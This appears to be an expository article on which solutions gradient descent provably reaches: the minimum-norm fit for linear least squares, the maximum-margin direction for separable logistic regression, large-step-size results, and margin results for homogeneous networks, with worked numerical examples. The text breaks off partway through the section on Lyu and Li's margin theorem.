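# What gradient descent provably prefers: maximum-margin theorems and the refuted nuclear-norm conjecture

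## Training problems with many perfect solutions, and which one gradient descent finds

Implicit bias, also called implicit regularization, is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions of a training problem and not others, even though all of them solve the problem equally well. A large neural network can usually fit its training examples perfectly in many different ways. These solutions give different outputs on examples outside the training set, so the trained network's behaviour depends on which one the algorithm reaches. Researchers have proved exactly which one that is for a few simple kinds of model. For another simple kind, products of matrices, researchers conjectured a neat answer in 2017 that fitted many experiments, but later work refuted it.

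### Loss, gradient descent and the starting point

A model, for this purpose, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. The smallest useful example has two weights, x₁ and x₂. It takes two input numbers, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. Suppose the training data consist of a single example, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct answer 5. The model then fits the data perfectly whenever

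x₁ + 2x₂ = 5.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model fits the training data. A common choice is the squared error, halved here for convenience: L(x) = ½(x₁ + 2x₂ − 5)². It equals 12.5 at the weights (0, 0), 8 at (1, 0), and zero at every perfect fit. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the example the gradient is (x₁ + 2x₂ − 5) · (1, 2), which is the error multiplied by the input. Gradient descent moves the weights a little way against the gradient, computes the gradient afresh and repeats:

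new x = x − η∇L(x),

where η is the step size. From (0, 0) the gradient is (−5, −10), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.5, 1). The weights at which the procedure begins are its initialization. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, computes each step from a random handful of training examples instead of all of them.

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The weights follow a smooth path that solves the differential equation dx/dt = −∇L(x). In the example, the path from the origin is x(t) = (1 − e^(−5t)) · (1, 2). Many theorems about implicit bias cover only gradient flow because it is often easier to analyze, as Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

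One equation cannot determine two weights, so (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) all give zero loss, as does every other point on the line through them. On a new example with inputs 1 and 0, these four settings predict 5, 3, 1 and 0 respectively. The same thing happens whenever a linear model has more weights than training examples. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that with n examples, p weights and no redundancy among the examples, the perfect fits form a flat space of dimension p − n. Such a model with a million weights and fifty thousand examples has 950,000 independent directions in which its weights can move without changing any training prediction.

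### Why the choice became a central question

Making a network larger than it needs to be to fit its training data can reduce its error on new data. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) found this in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, where they trained larger and larger networks with one hidden layer on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero, but the error on new images kept falling as more units were added. Classical statistics predicts that the extra units would increase this error, because a model flexible enough to match anything will also match the accidents of its training data. Statisticians call this overfitting.

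Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks had lower test error only because they could better express the true rule. They first trained a very small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and then relabelled all the images with its predictions. A small network could now express the rule exactly, yet larger ones still had lower test error, even after they randomized five percent of the labels. The researchers concluded that most of the ways a large network could fit the training data perfectly would overfit badly, and that the optimization was leading to a fit of low "complexity", in some sense they could not yet specify.

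Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this difficulty in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, then trained them again with every label replaced by a random one. An Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images both times. On test images, it scored 85.75 percent after training on the true labels and 9.78 percent after training on the random ones, about the same as guessing. These runs used no explicit regularization, meaning no penalty or other device added to constrain the model. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels.

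Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can match any labels on n examples with d inputs each. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The n examples can include the training images with correct labels and the test images with wrong ones, so some setting of a large enough network's weights classifies every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. Ordinary training does not end at such a setting, but the training loss cannot be the reason, because it is zero there too.

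Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that an algorithm confined to a simple class of models would have failed to fit the random labels. This suggests that gradient descent can reach more than a small, simple part of what the network can express. The remaining candidate explanation is the way the algorithm chooses among perfect fits to the particular data it receives. The underlying puzzle is older than either experiment. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) dates it at least to work by Bartlett in 1996, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it and prompting a large research effort.

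### Ways to measure a solution: norms and rank

Neyshabur and colleagues guessed that the hidden complexity might be a norm, which is a measure of the size of a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm, or ℓ₂ norm, is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares; for (1, 2) it is √5, about 2.24. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of absolute values, which for (1, 2) is 3. Which perfect fit is smallest depends on the norm. Among the perfect fits on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, the point (1, 2) has the smallest Euclidean norm, but (0, 2.5) has the smallest ℓ₁ norm.

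For guidance they looked at a network with its ReLUs removed. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, which is the same as multiplying it by the product of the two. Three measures of a matrix's size and simplicity recur in this subject. A 2 × 2 matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse (possibly a flattened one), and the singular values of the matrix are the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes. In general, they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matrix times its transpose. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm, or trace norm, is the sum of the singular values. A matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3 and 1, rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has singular values 5 and 0, so its rank is 1 and its nuclear norm is 5. Its trace, the sum of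 its diagonal entries, is also 5. Trace and nuclear norm are equal for every positive semidefinite matrix, which is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

A low-rank matrix is simple in a natural sense, because all its rows are combinations of a few rows. But finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is computationally intractable in general. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) showed that for many random sets of equations, minimizing the nuclear norm, which is tractable, also recovers the lowest-rank matrix.

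Minimizing the rank and minimizing the nuclear norm can also give different matrices. One example is the 2 × 2 matrix with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, z), where z is unknown. Its rank is 1 only at z = 4, but its nuclear norm is smallest at z = 1, where the norm is 4 and the rank is 2. If the matrix must also be positive semidefinite, then z must be at least 4, and z = 4 minimizes both the rank and the nuclear norm.

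Neyshabur and colleagues cited an identity that links the nuclear norm to training. The nuclear norm of a matrix equals half the sum of the squared entries of two factors whose product is that matrix, when the factors are chosen to make that sum as small as possible. Small weights in the factors therefore mean a small nuclear norm in the product. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* that gradient descent on the factors, started close to zero, reaches the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

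### The minimum-norm theorem

For a linear model with squared error, a short argument shows which perfect fit gradient descent finds. Suppose the rows of a matrix A are the training inputs, the list b contains the correct answers, and Ax = b has at least one solution. Each solution is a perfect fit. If gradient descent on ½‖Ax − b‖² starts at x = 0 and converges to a perfect fit, it converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

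The proof begins with the gradient, Aᵀ(Ax − b), which is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on that example. Every step is therefore a linear combination of training inputs. Since the weights start at zero, they are always such a combination too, and so is their limit, x*.

Any other perfect fit has the form x* + z, with z ≠ 0. Both fit the data, so Az = 0, which means z is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to x*. By Pythagoras, ‖x* + z‖² = ‖x*‖² + ‖z‖², so the other fit is longer than x*.

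In the example, every step is in the direction (1, 2). With step size 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and the error halves each time. The weights converge to (1, 2), where the line of perfect fits meets the line through the origin in that direction.

The theorem assumes that gradient descent converges. With step size 0.4, the weights in the example jump from (0, 0) to (2, 4) and back forever, because each step carries them past a perfect fit to a point equally far on the other side. Any positive step size below 0.4 converges. In general, the step size must be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) stresses that whether training reaches a perfect fit and which perfect fit it reaches are separate questions, and that theorems on implicit bias typically answer only the second. The first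 question is easy for linear models but often not for networks.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved a matrix version of the theorem in 2017 by checking the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a method that later results also use. For example, consider minimizing ½(x₁² + x₂²) subject to x₁ + 2x₂ = 5. At the minimum, the objective's gradient, (x₁, x₂), must be a multiple of the constraint's gradient, (1, 2), since otherwise moving along the constraint line could reduce the objective. The KKT conditions are therefore x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 and (x₁, x₂) = ν(1, 2) for some number ν, called the multiplier. Their only solution is (1, 2), with ν = 1. Gradient descent from zero satisfies the second condition at every step and the first in the limit. When the constraints are inequalities, the multipliers must also have the right sign, and any constraint that holds strictly has a multiplier of zero.

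In this problem a KKT point is certain to be the best solution, because the quantity to minimize and the constraint are both convex. In general, a KKT point may not be the best solution. For example, if the problem is to minimize x² subject to (x − 1)(x + 2) = 0, both x = 1 and x = −2 satisfy the KKT conditions, but x² is 1 at the first point and 4 at the second. For neural networks, showing that training reaches a KKT point is much weaker than showing that it reaches the best solution.

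### What the starting point contributes

Suppose training starts at (1, 0) instead. The error there is −4, and the steps still run in the direction (1, 2), so the weights move along the line (1, 0) + s(1, 2). They reach the line of perfect fits at s = 0.8, which gives (1.8, 1.6). This is not the smallest perfect fit, since its Euclidean norm is about 2.41, against 2.24 for (1, 2).

To see why, we can split the starting point into two parts, (1, 0) = 0.2 · (1, 2) + 0.4 · (2, −1). The direction (2, −1) is perpendicular to the training input, so moving along it changes no training prediction, and the gradient has no component in it. Training therefore raises the first coefficient from 0.2 to 1 and leaves the second at 0.4. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general theorem that gradient descent on a linear model reaches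 the perfect fit closest to its initialization. If the initialization is zero, this is the perfect fit with the smallest norm. According to *Direction Matters* (2020), the name "minimum-norm bias" became common only because training usually starts at zero.

Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the limit is the same for every step size that leads to a perfect fit and for every way of drawing the random examples in stochastic gradient descent, since each partial gradient is still a combination of training inputs. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one, also leaves the limit unchanged if training starts at zero. The result holds for squared error and for any other loss that reaches its minimum only at the correct answer.

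### Does the smallest norm predict well?

None of this shows that the selected fit predicts well. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the theorem for stochastic gradient descent, tested the minimum-norm solution on MNIST, using a linear model on a very large set of features computed from the images. It misclassified 1.2 percent of the test images. After a preprocessing step that extracts edges and textures, the error fell to 0.6 percent, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. A low norm therefore does not by itself guarantee good prediction. Norm may still help rank solutions to the same problem, since the two norms here come from different inputs. The same paper reports that perfect fits deliberately built to predict badly have much larger norms than the minimum.

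Hastie and colleagues calculated the prediction error of the minimum-norm fit for several kinds of random data and compared it with that of ridge regression, which penalizes the squared norm and so fits the training data imperfectly. A well-chosen penalty always beats the minimum-norm fit when the true weights are unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most. But if the true weights align with those directions, the minimum-norm fit of a very large model can be the best choice.

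Researchers disagree about how much a general theory can add. Vardi thinks standard bounds for predictors of small norm can explain why the linear case generalizes. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, and they know of no theorem that connects the low norm of an individual model to good prediction. They add that if a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, a perfect fit has a training error of zero and a true error of at least a tenth, so no bound on the difference can shrink toward zero however much data one collects. This objection is strongest for noisy data, and norm-based bounds can be more useful when the labels are clean. In either case, a theorem about which solution gradient descent reaches does not show how well the model predicts without a further argument.

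### The parts of an implicit-bias theorem

The minimum-norm theorem also depends on how we parameterize the model. With the same training example, we can write x₁ = u₁² and x₂ = u₂² and run gradient flow on u₁ and u₂. The loss is the same function of x₁ and x₂, but the path is different because a weight near zero now moves very slowly. If u₁ and u₂ both start at 1, the flow ends with (x₁, x₂) near (1.35, 1.82). If both start at 0.1, it ends near (0.16, 2.42), and from 0.01 it ends near (0.016, 2.49). As the starting value α shrinks, the end point approaches (0, 2.5), the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. Zhao derives the general rule and warns that training must run to its end for each fixed α before α is taken to zero. At α = 0, the gradient vanishes and the weights never move.

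Changing the optimizer can have a similar effect. At each step, coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, so in the original example it would change only x₂ and go straight from (0, 0) to (0, 2.5).

The loss affects what kind of result one can prove. Squared error has its minimum at finite weights, so a theorem can describe where the weights end up. The logistic loss, which is standard for classification, keeps falling as the weights of a correct classifier grow, so the weights never converge to a point. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore distinguish between a limit point and a limit direction, and the maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers is about the limit direction.

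A complete theorem on implicit bias thus has to name six things. For the two results worked out above, they are these:

| Part | Weights trained directly | Weights written as squares |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Linear in x | Linear in x, with each xᵢ = uᵢ² |
| Loss | Squared error | Squared error |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent, with steps small enough to converge | Gradient flow on u |
| Initialization | x = 0 | Every uᵢ = α, with α positive |
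| Limit taken | Training time to infinity | Training time to infinity, then α to zero |
| Quantity selected | Smallest Euclidean norm among perfect fits | Smallest ℓ₁ norm among perfect fits with no negative weight |

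## 2017–2018: the maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers

On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights, so the question is which direction the weights take. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the direction with the largest margin, even though the loss has no term for the margin or the size of the weights.

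### Scores, separable data and the margin

A linear classifier predicts one of two classes, +1 or −1, from the sign of a linear model's output. An example's score is the output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the classifier is right. Replacing an example x with label −1 by −x with label +1 doesn't change its score. We can therefore treat every label as positive and write the score as w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The logistic loss on an example with score u is log(1 + e^(−u)), where log is the natural logarithm.

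Training data are linearly separable if some weights give every example a positive score. This is a weak condition for very large models. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that data are separable with high probability when the number of inputs per example far exceeds the number of examples.

The margin of a separating classifier is its smallest score on the training data divided by the Euclidean norm of its weights. Geometrically, it is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The division is needed because doubling the weights doubles every score but changes no prediction. If we rescale the weights until the smallest score is exactly 1, the margin is 1/‖w‖. The largest margin therefore belongs to the solution of

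minimize ‖w‖² subject to w·x ≥ 1 for every training example x.

This problem is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). It has a unique solution, ŵ, and the support vectors are the examples whose score at ŵ is exactly 1.

### The theorem and its conditions

Soudry and colleagues assume the following:

- The data are linearly separable.
- The loss is a positive function of the score that decreases to zero. Its slope changes at a rate of at most some number β, and does not fade to zero for very negative scores.
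- The loss has an exponential tail. For large scores u its slope is close to −e^(−u), with a relative error that also shrinks exponentially.
- The step size is constant and below 2/(βσ²), where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of training inputs.

Training can start anywhere, and the loss need not be convex. The logistic loss meets the conditions with β = 1/4. The exponential loss, e^(−u), has the right tail, but no single β works for every u, so Soudry and colleagues cover it by requiring a step size below 1 divided by the initial loss. The tail condition matters because later research that they cite found that losses with polynomial or heavier tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction.

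Under these conditions, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the residual ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and stays bounded for almost every dataset. Since log t outgrows the residual, w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

### Why the weights grow without limit

Suppose the weights v separate the data. The gradient of the loss is a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by the slope of the loss at its score. The inner product of this gradient with v is negative, because every term is a negative slope times a positive score v·x. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights.

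Gradient descent with a small enough step on a smooth loss still drives the gradient to zero. Both facts can hold only if the weights grow without limit and every score goes to infinity, which also takes the loss to zero. But predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, and that direction can converge.

The growth of the weights also explains why the direction they converge to does not depend on the starting point, unlike the solution under squared error. Gradient descent cannot remove any part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, but the rest of the weight vector grows until that part is negligible by comparison. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (2026) studies training from initial weights far from zero, which goes through a correction phase before it increases the margin.

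### Why the direction has the largest margin

The proof idea is easiest to see with the exponential loss. Suppose the direction of w(t) converges to w∞, so that w(t) ≈ g(t)w∞ for some growing number g(t). The gradient then scales each example x by a factor of about e^(−g(t) w∞·x). If w∞·x is 1 for one example and 1.5 for another, the first example's factor is e⁵ ≈ 148 times the second's when g = 10, and about 22,000 times when g = 20. As g grows, the examples with the smallest w∞·x come to dominate the gradient.

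From then on, each step adds a combination of those examples with positive coefficients. These steps make up nearly all of the weight vector in the long run, so w∞ is itself such a combination. After rescaling so that the smallest score is 1, we have

ŵ = Σ αₙxₙ, where αₙ ≥ 0, and αₙ = 0 whenever ŵ·xₙ > 1.

These are the KKT conditions of the SVM problem. That problem is convex, so any point that satisfies them is the solution.

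This argument assumes that the direction converges. The full proof instead starts from the candidate ŵ log t and shows that the difference between the weights and this candidate stays bounded. Between steps t and t + 1, the candidate grows by about ŵ/t. Each support vector has a score of log t under the candidate, so its factor in the gradient is e^(−log t) = 1/t, and the leading terms cancel. Except in degenerate cases, the remainder at each step is at most a constant times t^(−ν) with ν > 1, so the remainders have a finite sum.

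A dataset is degenerate if a support vector has a multiplier of zero. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) both have score 1 at ŵ = (1, 0), but ŵ is a multiple of the first point alone. In gradient flow on these two points, the first weight grows like log t and the second like log log t. The direction still converges to (1, 0), but more slowly. Datasets drawn from a continuous distribution are degenerate with probability zero.

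### An exact case

Take the two points (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with positive labels, and run gradient flow on the exponential loss from zero. The loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), so the two weights evolve separately:

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 2e^(−2w₂).

The solutions are w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t). The SVM constraints w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1 give ŵ = (1, 0.5), so the ratio w₂/w₁ should approach 0.5.

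| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Ratio w₂/w₁ | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.86 | 0.77 | 0.791 | 0.12 |
| 10³ | 6.91 | 4.15 | 0.60 | 0.857 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁶ | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.55 | 0.876 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 69.31 | 35.35 | 0.51 | 0.891 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0.50 | 0.894 | 0 |

The ratio begins near 2, because the first movement is in the direction (1, 2) and the longer example has more influence. For large t, it is close to 0.5 + 0.693/log t, so halving the remaining gap to 0.5 requires squaring the training time.

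The residual w(t) − ŵ log t converges to (0, 0.693), which follows from the multipliers 1 and ¼ in ŵ = 1·(1, 0) + ¼·(0, 2). The second example's factor in the gradient must be a quarter of the first's. Adding 0.693 to w₂ multiplies the second factor by e^(−2 × 0.693) = ¼.

If the flow starts from (0, 5) instead, then w₂ = ½ log(e¹⁰ + 4t). The ratio at t = 10³ is 0.74 rather than 0.60, but at t = 10⁶ it is 0.55 from either starting point.

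### Rates, and what further training improves

Soudry and colleagues proved that these rates hold in general. The loss falls as 1/t. The distance between w(t)/‖w(t)‖ and the maximum-margin direction falls as 1/log t for almost every dataset, and as (log log t)/log t at worst. The gap between the current margin and the largest possible margin also falls as 1/log t. Simple examples show that these rates are tight, except possibly for the log log t factors.

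The direction therefore matters in practice only if training runs far beyond the point where the loss looks negligible. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) calls the alignment "notoriously slow" and studies a weaker form of it that can appear earlier. A few unusual examples can lengthen the delay, because they may determine the maximum margin but have little effect on early training. *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (2022) analyzes data in which common examples have a large margin and rare ones a much smaller margin. Its bound for the first steps depends on the large margin.

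The slow rate could explain why test accuracy sometimes improves after the training error has reached zero. The margin is still growing then, and, as Vardi notes, standard generalization bounds are stronger for classifiers with larger margins. Meanwhile, the validation loss can rise. If the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies a validation example, the score on that example goes to minus infinity like −log t, so its loss grows like log t. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise monitoring the validation error rate instead of the validation loss.

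They illustrated this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, and the norm of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that margin growth helps after a perfect fit. The validation error had already reached 9.1 percent at epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07 percent of the training images, and the remaining 3,600 epochs lowered it by only 0.2 points. The linear theorem also does not cover a network whose layers all train at once.

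Running gradient descent to its limit can be a mistake when labels are noisy, because fitting noisy training data perfectly risks both overfitting and inaccurate probabilities. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares the limit with gradient descent stopped at a suitable finite time. The stopped version is consistent, meaning its error approaches the best possible as data accumulate, and its predicted probabilities become accurate.

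### Earlier results on margins

Researchers already knew that AdaBoost tends to increase margins, although it wasn't explicitly designed to. AdaBoost builds a classifier by adding up simple classifiers one at a time, with more emphasis on the examples that the current sum gets wrong. In 1998 Schapire and colleagues argued that it succeeds because it tends to produce a large ℓ₁ margin, which is the smallest score divided by the ℓ₁ norm of the weights. AdaBoost is a form of coordinate descent on the exponential loss, and later work proved that it converges to the maximum ℓ₁ margin if the steps are small enough. Coordinate descent and gradient descent therefore reach different solutions here, as they do in the squared-error example.

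Rosset and colleagues proved a closely related result in 2004. They added an explicit penalty, λ times a power of a chosen norm, to losses of the same kind and studied the weights that minimize the total. As λ goes to zero, the direction of those weights approaches the maximum-margin direction for that norm, though the two generally differ at any fixed positive λ. Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent without a penalty has the same effect as a vanishing Euclidean penalty. They remark that this may not surprise people who already associate gradient descent with the Euclidean norm, but they knew of no earlier statement of it.

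### Intercepts, several classes and overlapping data

Many classifiers add a constant b, the intercept, to the output so that the decision boundary need not pass through the origin. The usual way to train b is to treat it as the weight on an extra input that equals 1 for every example. The theorem then applies to the enlarged weight vector, so the selected classifier minimizes ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard SVM minimizes ‖w‖² alone, and the two boundaries can differ. Suppose there is one input, with a positive example at 5 and a negative example at −1. The standard SVM puts the boundary at their midpoint, 2, while gradient descent's boundary converges to 1, given by w = 0.5 and b = −0.5.

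The theorem extends to more than two classes. For almost every separable dataset, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which generalizes the logistic loss, converges in direction to the solution of a multiclass SVM.

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, analyzed data that no linear classifier separates. They put an example in the separable part if some weights give it a positive score without giving any other example a negative one. On the remaining examples, any weights that get one right get another wrong, so the loss on these examples is minimized at finite weights. Under gradient descent, the weights converge to this minimizer in the directions that the remaining examples span. In the perpendicular directions, the weights grow like log t, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier for the separable part.

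For example, suppose the input (0, 1) appears three times, twice with a positive label and once with a negative one, and the input (1, 3) appears once with a positive label. The repeated input fixes w₂ at log 2 ≈ 0.69, where its predicted probability of a positive label is 2/3. Only w₁ keeps growing, so the direction converges to (1, 0), which differs from the limit in the separable example.

For separable data, Ji and Telgarsky independently covered the degenerate cases that the first version of Soudry and colleagues' paper had left out. Ji and Telgarsky's bound on the distance to the maximum-margin direction is weaker, about the square root of (log log t)/log t. They also showed that gradient descent's weights approach the same direction as the lowest-loss weights of equal norm, which connects gradient descent to optimization with an explicit constraint.

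### Large steps

The limit on the step size guarantees that the loss falls at every step. For the logistic loss on the points (1, 0) and (0, 2), the limit is 2. Neural networks often train with step sizes above such limits, in a regime called the edge of stability, where the loss oscillates but still falls in the long run.

Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that the maximum-margin limit still holds for the logistic loss with any constant step size. They assumed that the data are not degenerate and that the support vectors span the same space as all the examples. With the exponential loss, gradient descent can diverge. On the points (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), with step size 4 and starting weights (0, 1), the second weight goes from 1 to −8.4 and then past 10,000. It changes sign at every step, and the loss goes to infinity. The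 slope of the exponential loss grows with the size of a mistake, so each overshoot causes a larger one. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, which limits the size of each step.

Separability also matters. Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024) showed in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* that when the data is not linearly separable, gradient descent can settle into a permanent cycle, even at some step sizes for which it would converge if it started near the minimum.

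Large steps can make the loss fall much faster. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) proved that with step size η, the loss oscillates for at most on the order of η steps, then falls steadily, to roughly 1/(ηt) at step t. If η is proportional to the total number of steps T, the final loss is about 1/T². On some datasets, a constant step size that never causes oscillation cannot do better than about 1/T.

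In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) found a bound on how long the oscillation lasts when the examples have two inputs, and this bound does not depend on η. To keep oscillating, the weights must jump back and forth across the region of low loss. That region widens along the maximum-margin direction, and each jump multiplies the progress in that direction by at least a fixed factor. They conjectured that a similar bound holds for any number of inputs.

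*Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) disproved the conjecture. For n examples with d inputs each and a small enough margin, the worst-case length grows like (log η)^min(n − 2, d − 2). With three or more inputs, an example can repeatedly lose almost all its influence and then regain it. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) independently proved an upper bound that is also a power of log η.

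In *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, Musat and Boumal (2026) proved that, for a given dataset with margin γ, the oscillation ends within about 4n/γ² steps whenever η is large enough. This doesn't contradict the result of Wen and colleagues, because they choose a new worst-case dataset for each η, while Musat and Boumal fix the dataset and then raise η until it is large enough for that dataset.

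Their proof also shows why a low loss does not imply a large margin. As η goes to infinity, gradient descent with its weights divided by η becomes a version of the perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that adds misclassified examples to the weights until none remain. The perceptron stops at a separating classifier, which need not have the largest margin. On the points (1, 0) and (0, 2), a single step of size 100 on the logistic loss takes the weights from zero to (50, 100). The loss is then about 2 × 10⁻²², but the ratio w₂/w₁ is 2 and the margin is 0.447, half of the maximum. The theorem of Wu, Braverman and Lee still guarantees a limiting ratio of 0.5, but the first weight needs roughly 10²⁰ further steps to grow by 1.

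Even that guarantee applies only to a fixed step size η as t goes to infinity, so it does not cover an η that increases with the length of training. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues say that the existing maximum-margin results no longer apply in that case, and that their own bound on the weights is too loose to show a good margin.

Two results for step sizes that change during training also concern the loss rather than the margin. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) set each step size to roughly a large constant divided by the current loss, and average the weights over the run. This reaches any target loss after 1/γ² steps if the constant is large enough, and no method that uses only gradients of the training loss can find a separating classifier in substantially fewer steps on every dataset. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic)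 Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that the loss falls exponentially, without oscillation, under a preset schedule of increasing step sizes. Soudry and colleagues cite a method that improves the margin's convergence rate from 1/log t to (log t)/√t by rescaling the gradient on the exponential loss.

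## 2019–2021: margins in deep homogeneous networks

As with a linear classifier, the predictions of many deep networks depend only on the direction of the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, used this property to extend much of the linear theorem to these networks. Despite the title, they proved only that training approaches a KKT point of the margin problem, not that the margin ends up as large as possible. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, found a network with two hidden units whose margin can end at less than half the maximum.

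### Which networks are homogeneous

Write θ for the list of all the weights in a network and Φ(θ; x) for its output on the input x. The network is homogeneous of order L if

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x) for every c > 0 and every x.

For example, the network v·ReLU(wx) has one hidden unit. Its output on the input 1 is 6 when w = 2 and v = 3, and 24 when w = 4 and v = 6. Doubling both weights multiplies the output by 2², so L = 2. In general, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, so each layer of a ReLU network without biases contributes one factor of c, and L is the number of layers. Convolutional layers and max-pooling preserve homogeneity, as do Leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

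A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result. Biases in the first layer preserve homogeneity, because multiplying v, w and b by c > 0 multiplies v·ReLU(wx + b) by c². But v·ReLU(wx) + b is not homogeneous, because its first term is multiplied by c² and its second only by c. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, usually break homogeneity for the same reason, so standard residual networks and transformers are not homogeneous.

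As before, an example's score is the output multiplied by the correct label. The normalized margin is the smallest training score divided by ‖θ‖^L, and the weights with the largest normalized margin solve

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to a score of at least 1 on every training example.

If the largest normalized margin is γ*, the smallest possible ‖θ‖² is γ*^(−2/L). For a two-layer network this is 1/γ*, so doubling the largest margin halves the smallest squared norm. The problem resembles the hard-margin SVM, but the scores are not linear in the weights and the constraints are not convex.

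### A margin that never decreases

Lyu and Li's analysis begins once the training loss, summed over the examples, falls below 1 for the exponential loss or log 2 for the logistic loss. A single misclassified example would add at least that much to the sum, so below this threshold the network classifies every training example correctly. They assume that training reaches this point.

From then on, they track a smoothed version of the normalized margin. For the exponential loss it is

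γ̃(θ) = log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L.

With n training examples, log(1/loss) is at most the smallest score and at least the smallest score minus log n. The smoothed margin is therefore never above the ordinary one, and the gap between them is at most (log n)/‖θ‖^L. Lyu and Li proved the following for gradient flow:

- The smoothed margin never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights is changing.
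- The loss goes to zero and the norm of the weights to infinity, so the gap between the two margins vanishes.
- Every limit direction of the weights is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem.

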